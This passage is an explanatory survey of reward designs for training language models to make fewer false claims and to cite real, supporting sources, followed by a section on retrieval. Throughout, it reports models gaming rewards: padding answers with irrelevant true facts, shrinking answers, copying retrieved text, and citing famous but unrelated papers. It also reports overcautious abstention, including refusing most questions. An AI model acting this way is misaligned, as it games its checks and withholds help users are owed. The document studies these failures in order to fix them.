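r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the current model, π, have moved from those of the original, π_ref. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. The team used 0.001 for Qwen3-8B and 0.003 for the smaller Qwen3-4B.

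To decide how strongly to reinforce each answer, Binary RAR uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm common in the training of reasoning models. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group and computes an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers and the verifier finds no contradiction in two of them. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The two rewarded answers each have an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and the other six −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the two rewarded answers more likely and those of the other six less likely, in proportion to these advantages. GRPO also removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set range in one update.

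Each answer's advantage depends on the rewards of the whole group. If only one answer in eight earns the reward, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success has a large effect. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward.

Under this reward, an answer with 29 true claims and one false one scores 0, the same as an answer with 30 false ones. Leaving out a doubtful statement can therefore raise the score but never lower it. "I don't know" scores 1, the same as a correct answer, because it contradicts nothing. Only the drift penalty keeps the model from giving that reply every time.

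The verifier ignores claims that the stored pages don't address. A web page about Lübeck's trade, for example, is unlikely to contradict a reference to an invented article called "Herring Tolls in Medieval Lübeck". Binary RAR therefore does little to directly discourage fabricated citations, and other teams have designed rewards that score the citations themselves.

### What Binary RAR changed

Chen, Asai and colleagues measured false claims in two kinds of long answers, biographies and descriptions of people and things that users had asked chatbots about. They also counted wrong answers on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. For both question sets, they prompted the model to say "I don't know" if it was unsure. AlpacaEval uses a language model to score the overall quality of answers, and higher scores are better.

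| Training of Qwen3-8B | False claims in long answers | Wrong on PopQA | Wrong on GPQA | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 54.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 65.2% | 49.1% | 53.0 |
| Rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 68.8% | 48.0% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore (share of claims supported) | 40.6% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 53.9 |

The paper's introduction reports that long-form hallucination fell from 76.2% to 45.8%, but that result is for biographies alone. On the other long-form test, the rate fell from 47.6% to 29.2%. The average of the two fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, which is the 39.3% relative reduction given in the abstract. The abstract also reports "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" on PopQA and GPQA, but these figures are percentage points. The relative reductions are 62% and 43%.

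In long answers, the model improved by making fewer claims. The average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

On short-answer questions, the improvement came from abstention. The trained model declined to answer 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. It answered about 18% of all PopQA questions correctly, compared with about 20% before training. When the researchers made both versions guess, the trained model got 20.6% right and the original 20.2%, so training had neither reduced the model's factual recall nor improved it much. When the trained model could abstain, about 60% of the PopQA answers it gave were still wrong.

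Across ten tests of general abilities, including mathematics, programming and following instructions, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 61.6 to 62.2. Qwen3-4B's average fell from 58.7 to 58.2, while its rate of false claims in long answers fell from 66.2% to 37.7%. The researchers stopped training whenever a score on any of the ten tests dropped by more than 10%, so these averages depend partly on that rule.

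### Saying less and changing the subject

A one-sentence answer that is true contains no errors, so a reward for accuracy alone encourages a model to write less. Binary RAR can also have this effect. In a comparison of drift penalties, it produced very short, uninformative answers with a β of 0.001 but not with 0.003.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had less success with an all-or-nothing reward of 1 for answers in which a judge found every factual sentence supported and 0 for all others. With Qwen3-4B, the share of fully supported answers rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but the answers covered less of what the questions called for. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the share rose from 20.6% to 51.2%, while the number of factual sentences per answer fell from 19.4 to 8.6. Early in that run, answers became so short that the team added a penalty for brevity.

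Wang, Yang and colleagues used a stricter judge, which may explain part of the difference. Their judge counted a sentence as an error if nothing supported it, while Binary RAR penalizes only contradictions. The stricter rule can penalize true statements that the judge fails to confirm, so it gives a model more incentive to leave such statements out.

Graded rewards try to give credit for content as well as accuracy. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, whose first version appeared in August 2025, VeriScore splits each answer into claims and checks them against web searches. If F of the T claims are supported, the reward is

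F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The three terms measure precision, detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two. Adding 1 to T avoids division by zero and penalizes very short answers. An answer with a single true claim scores 0.5 for precision, while an answer with nine claims, all true, scores 0.9. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

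The reward includes a relevance term because a model can increase its number of true claims by straying from the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney and that few details were available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was accurate and detailed but told the user almost nothing about Wildes.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with different parts of the reward and tested it on six sets of questions. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which a GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original's:

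| Parts of the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail without relevance produced the highest share of supported claims but also the answers that the judge rated lowest. The researchers found that the model had padded these answers with general statements that were true but irrelevant. Adding a relevance reward corrected this but lowered precision by a few points. The team trained its main model without the detail reward, although the paper presents it as one of three components.

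The main model cut the share of unsupported claims from 55.0% to 31.9%. DPO, applied after training on example answers, cut it to 32.2%, but the judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. In these experiments, checking answers during training therefore improved their usefulness more than their accuracy. In biographies, 52.9% of claims were still unsupported. Nobody checked the results by hand, and the evaluation used the original version of the same VeriScore method that had supplied the reward.

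### Rewards that list what an answer should cover

Counting true claims gives equal weight to a subject's date of birth and the color of their house. Two other designs specify which facts an answer should include.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, build each question's checklist from facts the model can already produce before training. The original model answers each question eight times, and software extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor details, form the checklist. The supported and refuted claims also serve as training examples for a small reward model, which learns to estimate whether a claim is true without looking it up.

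During training, a program compares each new answer with the checklist. If the checklist has ten facts, and the answer states six correctly, contradicts two and omits two, its recall is 6/10, or 0.6, and its precision on the facts it addresses is 6/8, or 0.75. The small reward model then scores every claim in the answer, including those outside the checklist. The best weighting the team found gives recall and precision a quarter each and the average claim score half, so an average of 0.8 would produce a factual reward of about 0.74. The full reward also includes smaller terms for readability, format and length.

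Dropping either part of the reward hurt recall or factual accuracy. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B's share of supported claims on FActScore was 46.8%, and its recall on a test of long answers about Wikipedia topics was 0.661. Training with only the truthfulness score raised the share of supported claims to 69.6% but lowered recall to 0.369. Training with only the checklist raised recall slightly and the share of supported claims to just 48.8%. Training with both gave 61.2% and a recall of 0.681.

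This method needs no retrieval while the model trains. After a one-time preparation of 20 hours, scoring an answer took about 2 seconds, compared with more than 10 for FActScore or VeriScore. The preparation does need Wikipedia, and it excludes claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes from both the checklist and the reward model's examples. The method therefore provides little training signal on obscure subjects. Li, Wang and colleagues designed it to help a model express what it already knows, not to teach it new facts.

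*From Refuse to Richness* instead uses a rubric, a list of required and optional points for each question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write one, and another model merges the two. An answer earns up to 0.8 for covering the required points and, if it covers all of them, up to 0.2 more for optional points. The final reward weights full support at 0.5, the rubric score at 0.4, and a judge's preference for the answer over the original model's at 0.1.

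Excluding the judge's preference, a fully supported answer scores 0.53 if it covers one of ten required points and at least 0.82 if it covers all ten, so the model gains by saying more. One unsupported sentence in the complete answer lowers its score to between 0.32 and 0.40, which still gives the model some credit for covering the subject.

For Qwen3-4B, Wang, Yang and colleagues report these results, with coverage and the checklist test scored from 0 to 1:

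| Reward | Fully supported answers | Rubric coverage | Separate checklist test | Creative writing, preferred to a fixed rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 0.126 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 0.090 | 10.8% |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 0.159 | 37.6% |
| Support, rubric and preference | 27.3% | 0.499 | 0.136 | 29.2% |

The model trained with the combined reward beat the untrained model on all four measures, but it lost most of the improvement in factual support. Despite the better averages, training made Qwen3-4B worse at writing biographies from memory, which matters for questions about the past. About 10% of its biographies were fully supported before training and fewer than 1% afterwards, whichever reward the team used. The gains came from the other tests, especially those that gave the model a document to read. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute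 the poor biographies to gaps in the model's knowledge, which this training did not address.

It is not clear that an all-or-nothing reward is better than a graded one. Chen, Asai and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if VeriScore found at least half of the claims supported and 0 otherwise, and the model's answers still became less useful. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward for fully supported answers with one based on the share of supported claims and found little difference. The choice between the two seems to matter less than what the checker counts as an error and whether the reward penalizes missing content.

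### Rewarding "I don't know"

Short questions allow a simpler reward, because a program can compare the reply with a known answer. Wei and colleagues used them to test the effect of giving no credit for abstention. One version of their reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The other gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. These are the averages over four sets of questions that the models answered from memory:

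| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Only right answers count | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Abstaining scores 0 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Only right answers count | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Abstaining scores 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

This experiment supports Kalai and colleagues' argument, which did not include such a test. Models stopped abstaining when it scored no better than a wrong answer. In a group with one wrong answer and one abstention, if both score −1, both have an advantage of 0, so training favors neither. If abstaining scores 0 instead, the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

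Rewarding only right answers can increase or reduce the number of wrong ones. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0% for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 55.3% to 43.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both models stopped abstaining altogether, but Llama's right answers rose from 38.7% to 56.3%, which was more than the drop in its abstentions.

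Training can also make a model abstain too often. With the three-way reward, Gao and colleagues' Qwen model declined to answer 83.0% of the questions and answered only 11.9% correctly, about half as many as before training. Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answer. Training favors abstaining in every such group, whatever the exact rewards. If the model starts to abstain every time, all rewards in a group are equal and learning stops.

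KARL makes the reward depend on whether the model seems to know the answer. If at least one answer in the group is right, right answers score +1 and both wrong answers and abstentions score −1. If none is right, abstaining scores +1 and a wrong answer scores −1. An initial stage also trains on some questions with a reward for right answers only, so that the model practices answering before it learns when to abstain.

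On Natural Questions, KARL cut Llama's wrong answers from 55.3% to 16.7% and raised its right answers from 38.7% to 42.7%. The three-way reward cut wrong answers further, to 11.5%, but also reduced right answers to 34.9%. KARL's rule wrongly counts a lucky guess as knowledge. If each of eight answers has a 10% chance of being right, there is a 57% chance that at least one is right, in which case the rule penalizes abstaining.

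In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why a drift penalty may fail to prevent this collapse. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question instead of abstaining. The reward's push and the penalty's pull back toward the original model are both proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01. As the model approaches total abstention, the penalty's pull therefore weakens along with the reward's push.

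Losses on hard questions can make a model more likely to abstain on easy ones too. This happens when answering everything would lose points on average and the model uses a shared confidence signal to decide whether to answer different questions. As it abstains more, the average reward rises from below zero toward zero, so the training curve seems to show progress. In Che and colleagues' experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped, within ten training steps, answering questions it could still solve.

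Dividing by the group's standard deviation also removes the effect of the penalty's size when attempts are rare. If one answer in a group of eight is an attempt and the other seven are abstentions, the attempt has an advantage of +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the penalty for errors. A penalty of 4.5 points is meant to make the model answer only when it is at least 82% sure, but once attempts become this rare, training pushes it toward a threshold of 50% instead.

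Che and colleagues propose having the model answer every question and report its confidence, c, from 0 to 1. One part of the reward is for being right, and the other is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the second part averages 0.79 when the model reports 0.7 but only 0.70 when it reports 1, so the reward favors accurate confidence. The software then hides answers below a chosen level of confidence. In the team's experiments with language models, this method raised accuracy, the number of questions answered and the reliability of the reported confidence.

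A small reward for abstaining can also greatly reduce wrong answers. In *Enhancing Reliability*, a right answer scores 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so guessing scores better on average than refusing only when confidence is above 10%. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 18.8% and its right answers rose from 33.7% to 41.2%. On SimpleQA, its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, but its right answers also fell, from 2.7% to 0.7%. Another model in the study learned to abstain much faster than it learned facts. Its wrong answers dropped sharply in the first 40 training steps, and its accuracy rose noticeably only after that.

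### The cost of training on reasoning

Developers now use reinforcement learning mainly to improve reasoning, with mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a program can check. This training can make models more likely to invent answers. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on competition mathematics and then gave them questions that have no answer. All four refused less often than before. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after.

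All the training problems had solutions, so a refusal never earned a reward. In one test, the researchers took a problem about consecutive numbers on a blackboard and removed the detail that the numbers start at 1, which left several possible answers. A model with the usual training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Comparisons of finished models support the same conclusion. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that 55.3% of the claims in long answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were unsupported, compared with 45.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length before answering. They found a similar gap between Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, at 61.7%, and its Qwen2.5-32B, at 48.6%. The models in each pair also differ in other parts of their training, so these gaps are weaker evidence than Song and colleagues' before-and-after tests.

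Song and colleagues address this by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding the model for saying "I don't know" to those. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable problems by altering solvable ones, and about 87% of a checked sample were unanswerable. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 85% of the same word problems. Two of the other models improved by a similar amount, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, refused only 4% and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems in its training. Accuracy on solvable mathematics usually fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, and by up to 10 on one small test.

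The models also became more cautious outside mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9% with the usual training. The questions included some that nobody could answer, such as where all aliens are located. Recognizing such questions is different from recognizing when the model doesn't know a fact that others do, such as the date of a treaty. The researchers did not report how often the models refused factual questions that do have answers, so the 99% refusal rate could reflect a good deal of excessive caution.

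Later work confirmed that the remedy works but found that it depends on the prompt. For *Enhancing Reliability*, Wang, Yang and colleagues included Song and colleagues' unanswerable problems in their training, and Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on a test set of such problems rose from 5.5% to 78.1%. They also trained a model on a set of prompts, only half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model no longer refused any of the unanswerable questions. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message.

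## Training with rewards for citations

A model can earn a reward for factual answers without citing anything. Other teams have rewarded citations directly. These rewards can depend on whether the cited work exists, supports the claim, or is the one an expert would have cited.

A citation can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the invented example, *Salt and Power in the Baltic* exists but doesn't cover how Lübeck's merchants paid their sailors. A travel website might state that they paid in salt, but a historian would look for a study of the merchants' accounts.

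The first systems trained by feedback to quote sources relied on human raters. OpenAI used RLHF to train WebGPT (2021), a version of GPT-3 that searched the web through a text-only browser, collected quotations and wrote answers that cited them. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) gave a word-for-word quotation from a web page with each answer, and raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. A quotation saves the rater from searching for evidence, but the page it comes from may be wrong. Newer systems mostly use software instead of raters.

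### Rewarding references that exist

Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a 2026 course project at Stanford University, trained Llama 3.1 8B to cite real works from memory. Goyal's hypothesis was that a model remembers more correct references than it normally produces, because predicting the next word gives it no particular reason to get them right. Training works as follows:

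1. The model answers a medical question four times, each time with a list of references.
2. If a reference includes a DOI, software looks it up in Crossref, a registry of DOIs for scholarly works, and compares the titles.
3. If there is no DOI or the lookup fails, the software searches Crossref and OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, for the title and authors.
4. The software counts the reference as valid if it finds a close enough match, with the title mattering most.
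5. The group-relative method used for factual rewards reinforces the answers that scored above the average of the four.

The reward for an answer with N references is

R = (valid − 2 × invalid)/N − 0.1 × (share of sentences without a citation)

An answer without any references scores −1. An answer with five valid and three invalid references, and no citation for two of its ten sentences, scores (5 − 6)/8 − 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.145. If the model had left out the three invalid references, leaving five of the ten sentences uncited, the answer would have scored 0.95. Apart from the small penalty for uncited sentences, an answer needs more than two thirds of its references to be valid for a positive score. If fewer than one third are valid, it scores worse than an answer with no references.

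Goyal trained the model on 1,479 questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each. The share of references that the software could not verify fell until step 750 and then rose slightly:

| Training step | Unverified references | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.5% | −1.56 |
| 250 | 81.6% | −1.46 |
| 500 | 81.0% | −1.46 |
| 750 | 76.7% | −1.31 |
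| 1,000 | 77.8% | −1.33 |
| 1,250 | 79.2% | −1.38 |
| 1,479 | 79.7% | −1.41 |

The fall of 8.8 percentage points is a relative reduction of about a tenth. Answers had 7.7 references on average, up from 7.2, and the number of verified references across the 160 answers rose from 168 to 287. A smaller 3-billion-parameter model also peaked at step 750. Goyal suggests that later updates moved the models too far from their original weights and weakened their memory of real references, but the decline after step 750 is small enough to be due to chance.

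The model's best score was −1.31, so it would have done better by citing nothing, which scores −1. It may have failed to learn this because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model produces, and answers without references were probably rare. A longer run or a different model could learn to cite nothing.

### Fewer DOIs and more famous papers

Goyal looked for six signs that the model was gaming the reward. The model did not start reusing references across questions, repeating references within an answer, mismatching citation numbers with the reference list or attaching four or more citations to one sentence. The improvement also came mostly from the worst answers, as the share of answers with no valid references fell from 39% to 28%.

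Answers with a positive reward averaged only 2.5 references before training, which suggests that they scored well by citing little. At step 750 they averaged 7.5, close to the average for all answers. But only three of 160 answers had a positive reward before training and four afterwards (about 2%), so this comparison is very weak evidence.

The share of references with a DOI fell from 54% to 14%, which makes the main result harder to interpret. Under Goyal's rules, a reference is invalid if its DOI leads to a different paper, even if the cited work exists. The same reference could pass without the DOI. Part of the improvement may therefore come from leaving out wrong DOIs rather than recalling more real works, and the published figures do not separate the two. Leaving out a wrong DOI makes a reference more accurate, but readers then have to search for the work by title.

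The reward also accepts some distorted citations, because the matching formula passes a reference with the exact title and year of a real work even if all its authors are wrong. On a test set of 47 references, the software accepted no fabricated ones but wrongly rejected about 7.7% of the real ones, including some conference papers and preprints. During training, these rejections penalize a model for citing real works that the indexes cover poorly.

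The trained model cited well-known sources more often. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89. This helped on a question about irritable bowel syndrome, where the best answer had two valid references out of eight before training and five out of nine afterwards, including a review in that journal. On a question about how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study of that effect, but the trained model cited better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. These papers earn the same reward as a relevant one because the software never compares a reference with the claim.

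This is student work with one training run per setting and 40 test questions. Goyal also used those same questions to identify the best step, so 76.7% is probably slightly too favorable. Model size had a larger effect than the training. Llama 3.1 70B, without this training, had 68.5% unverified references. Goyal lacked the computing power to train the larger model, so it is unclear whether the reward would help it as much.

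Checking that a cited paper exists is simpler when the model can search. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, trained one model to write peer reviews and another to write authors' replies. Both search a local index of 593,092 computer science papers, and the reward compares their citations with a log of what they retrieved, so the training needs no outside database to detect an invented paper. A paper in the log may still be irrelevant to the criticism it accompanies.

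### Rewarding citations that support their claims

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) trained Qwen3-8B to search the web and scientific papers and write long reports with citations. The search tools return short passages, called snippets, each with an identifier. To cite a source, the model marks the exact words of the claim and attaches the identifiers of the supporting snippets.

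Most of the reward comes from a rubric for each question. A separate citation reward works as follows:

1. Software splits the report into claims and collects the identifiers attached to each.
2. For a claim with citations, a language model judges whether the snippets support it fully (1), partially (0.5) or not at all (0). This is the claim's recall.
3. The judge also decides whether the snippets are relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). This is the claim's precision.
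4. A claim without citations has a precision of 1. Its recall is 1 if it needs no citation, as with a transition or summary, and 0 if it does.
5. The software combines recall and precision into a score for each claim, 2 × recall × precision/(recall + precision), or 0 if both are 0, and averages these scores.
6. It also calculates the share of cited identifiers that match a snippet the model retrieved.

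The citation reward is 0.6 times the average claim score plus 0.4 times the share of valid identifiers. Consider a report with four claims:

| Claim | Recall | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet fully supports it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Snippet supports part of it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Snippet is irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No citation, but needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average score is 0.42. If all three identifiers are valid, the citation reward is 0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 = 0.65. If the model invented one of them and the claim scores stayed the same, the reward would drop to 0.52. A report in which every citation has a valid identifier earns at least 0.4, even if none of the snippets supports any claim.

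Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, adapted this reward for another version of Qwen3-8B. They kept the scoring of claims and the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 but made the second part stricter. The score falls when citations are attached to very short fragments or bunched together in one part of the report, and rises with the number of different valid sources, up to six. The citation reward makes up 20% of the total reward, the rubric makes up 50%, and the rest is for format and searching.

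DeepRubric's main innovation is how it writes rubrics. It starts with a topic, retrieves documents on increasingly specific subtopics, and then derives both the question and the rubric from those documents. This ensures that the documents can support the facts the rubric requires.

Both teams tested their models on 100 questions about scientific literature. A separate language model, which neither team had used for rewards, judged citation precision (whether the cited passages were relevant) and citation recall (whether the claims had support).

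| System | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search, no further training | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| DR Tulu, trained on example answers | 65.3% | 51.6% |
| DR Tulu, after reinforcement learning | 90.5% | 71.6% |
| DeepRubric, trained on example answers | 83.9% | 61.4% |
| DeepRubric, after reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 72.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4% | 43.1% |
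| Ai2 ScholarQA with Claude Sonnet | 92.4% | 81.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised both measures considerably, and the two 8-billion-parameter models scored above OpenAI's much more expensive system. That comparison is not quite even, because OpenAI's system cites web addresses and the evaluators had to treat the whole page's text as its evidence. Ai2 ScholarQA, which runs a larger model through a fixed series of search and writing steps, had the best citations. Training with a citation reward is therefore not the only way to get well-supported claims.

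Zhu and colleagues also asked people to compare 30 pairs of reports without knowing which system wrote them. By majority vote, DeepRubric had the better citations in 11 pairs and DR Tulu in 7, with 12 ties. This sample is too small to establish a difference.

### How much the citation reward contributes

The citation reward may not have caused the improvement in citations, since the rubric was changing the model at the same time. Shao and colleagues tested the reward's effect by splitting a training run at step 650 into one branch that kept the reward and one that dropped it. At step 1,300, the branch with the reward averaged 60.6 over four tests of long reports, and the branch without it averaged 61.2. They conclude that the rubric was responsible for most of the improvement.

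This comparison is less informative about citations than about reports in general. Citation precision and recall make up half of the score on one of the four tests, or an eighth of the average, so if both fell by 10 points, the average would fall by only 1.25. The score on that test was 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without it, so a large drop in citation quality is unlikely. But both branches had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of leaving it out from the start.

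The main training run suggests the reward matters over a longer period. Shao and colleagues turned it off after step 650 because it had stopped improving and the calls to the judge greatly slowed training. They turned it back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000 because citation performance had dropped. The reward may therefore be more useful for maintaining good citations than for improving reports overall. No parallel run without the reward covers those last steps, so the size of its effect is unknown.

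Zhu and colleagues tested different ways of writing and revising rubrics, but they kept the citation reward in every version, so their experiments don't measure its effect.

A model can also game a reward for support. Shao and colleagues note that copying retrieved text word for word raises citation precision. Their system compares the model's answers during training and adds new criteria to the rubric, including penalties for habits such as copying. *DeepRubric*, by contrast, fixes its rubrics before training begins.

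In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), researchers reward search agents for citing evidence that supports a list of facts, and check that these facts connect to the final answer. When they removed the connection check, performance fell substantially, and the agents learned to find people or things that matched individual facts but were unrelated to the answer. The researchers give the reward only when the final answer is correct, because otherwise some wrong answers with well-supported facts would score above their group's average.

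### Rewarding the source an expert chose

The third kind of reward uses published citations as the correct answers. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) took passages from computer science papers, removed a citation from each, and trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B to find the missing paper. The model has at most five actions to search Semantic Scholar, a large index of academic papers, inspect the results, and select one paper. The reward is 1 if it selects the paper that the author cited and 0 otherwise.

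The model cannot invent a reference in this setup because it can only select a paper that its searches returned. The reward trains it to write better queries and to choose between real papers on similar subjects.

Choi and colleagues used 350 passages from 2024 for training and 299 from 2025 for testing. No paper that was a correct answer in the test had been one in the 2024 collection. The figures for the models are averages over three runs:

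| System | Found the cited paper |
|---|---|
| First result of a fixed search | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, no training | 49.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 49.7% |
| AttriCite (Qwen3-4B after training) | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.0% |

Training raised AttriCite's score by 10.4 percentage points (95% credible interval 6.4 to 14.5). It scored higher than gpt-oss-20b, which has five times as many parameters, but lower than GPT-5.4-mini and much lower than Gemma 4 31B. Its score on 143 biomedical passages also rose, from 42.9% to 54.1%, although its training covered only computer science.

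Most of the improvement came from better searching. The cited paper appeared in the search results for 58.6% of passages before training and 68.1% afterwards. When it did appear, the model selected it 84.2% of the time before training and 87.7% afterwards. Better searching alone would have raised the overall rate of selecting the cited paper to about 57.4% (68.1% × 84.2%), which accounts for roughly three quarters of the gain.

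The test is easier than real research in one respect, because Choi and colleagues kept only passages for which a simple search using the passage's words returned the cited paper among the top 20 results. A historian's source may share few words with the sentence that cites it, or may not be in Semantic Scholar at all. The team also did not compare reinforcement learning with training on examples of successful searches, which might have worked just as well.

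An author's choice of citation is an imperfect standard for rewarding a model. Several papers may support the same sentence, but the model earns no reward for citing a good alternative. Authors also sometimes cite papers that do not support their claims, and the reward would teach a model to do the same.

### What each reward leaves out

Suppose a model claims that Lübeck's merchants paid their sailors in salt, and that a historian supported the same claim with a study of the merchants' accounts. The three kinds of reward would treat the model's possible citations differently:

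| Citation | Existence | Support | Expert's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented article | Penalty | Little or no credit | Cannot be selected |
| A real book on another subject | Full credit | Little credit | No credit |
| A travel website that repeats the claim | Probably a penalty | Full credit | No credit |
| Another good study of the accounts | Full credit | Full credit | No credit |
| The historian's source | Full credit | Full credit | Full credit |

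The support reward does not measure whether a source is reliable, so a false claim can receive full credit if a retrieved page repeats it. Rewarding a match with an expert's choice makes use of the expert's judgment of sources, but only for passages where someone has already cited one. Goyal's existence reward measures neither relevance nor reliability.

These rewards also give the model little incentive to indicate that it has no source. In AttriCite, selecting the wrong paper and selecting none both score 0, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. In DR Tulu, a claim that needs a citation scores 0 whether the citation is missing or irrelevant, and an irrelevant citation with a valid identifier can raise the other part of the reward. Without a relevant source, the model can avoid the 0 only by dropping the claim. Goyal's reward does favor citing nothing over citing fake references,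 with −1 for no references and about −2 for a list of fake ones, but the trained model kept citing as much as before.

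## Retrieval from curated collections and the web

DR Tulu and AttriCite, two of the systems trained with citation rewards, search for papers before citing them. Searching also helps models without this training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. The documents may come from a curated collection, such as a case-law database, or from the open web.

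A model that cites only documents it has been given is unlikely to invent a source, but it can still pick the wrong document, misread the right one or add statements that none of the documents contain. With retrieval, citation errors therefore tend to involve real sources that do not support the claim.

### From a collection to an answer

Suppose a historian asks how Lübeck's merchants paid their sailors, and the answer is in a hypothetical study of the merchants' accounts. The collection must include that study, because no later step can make up for its absence, and the software must then find the right page.

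Most systems cut documents into short passages in advance, because a model cannot read a whole library for every question. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches 45 million open-access scientific papers. The system cuts their text into blocks of 250 words and adds the paper's title to each block. This produces about 234 million passages, an average of about five passages, or 1,300 words, per paper. Most articles are much longer, so the collection probably holds only the abstracts of many papers.

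Splitting a text into blocks can separate a statement from its context. One block of a study might read, "Many writers claim that they received their wages in salt," while the next explains why the accounts show otherwise. A model that receives only the first block could cite the study in support of the claim it rejects. Including the title with the block identifies the source but doesn't supply the missing argument.

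A neural network then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The software also makes an embedding of the question and looks for the closest passages, often by multiplying the question's list by each passage's list, number by number, and adding the products. With lists of only two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 against a passage at (0.6, 0.8), but 0.80 against one at (1, 0).

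Semantic search can match a question about paying sailors with a passage about seamen's wages, even though they share no important words. It is less reliable with names, dates and case numbers. For a question about merchants in Lübeck, a passage about merchants in Rostock may score almost as well as one about Lübeck. Keyword search handles exact names better but misses synonyms, so many systems use both.

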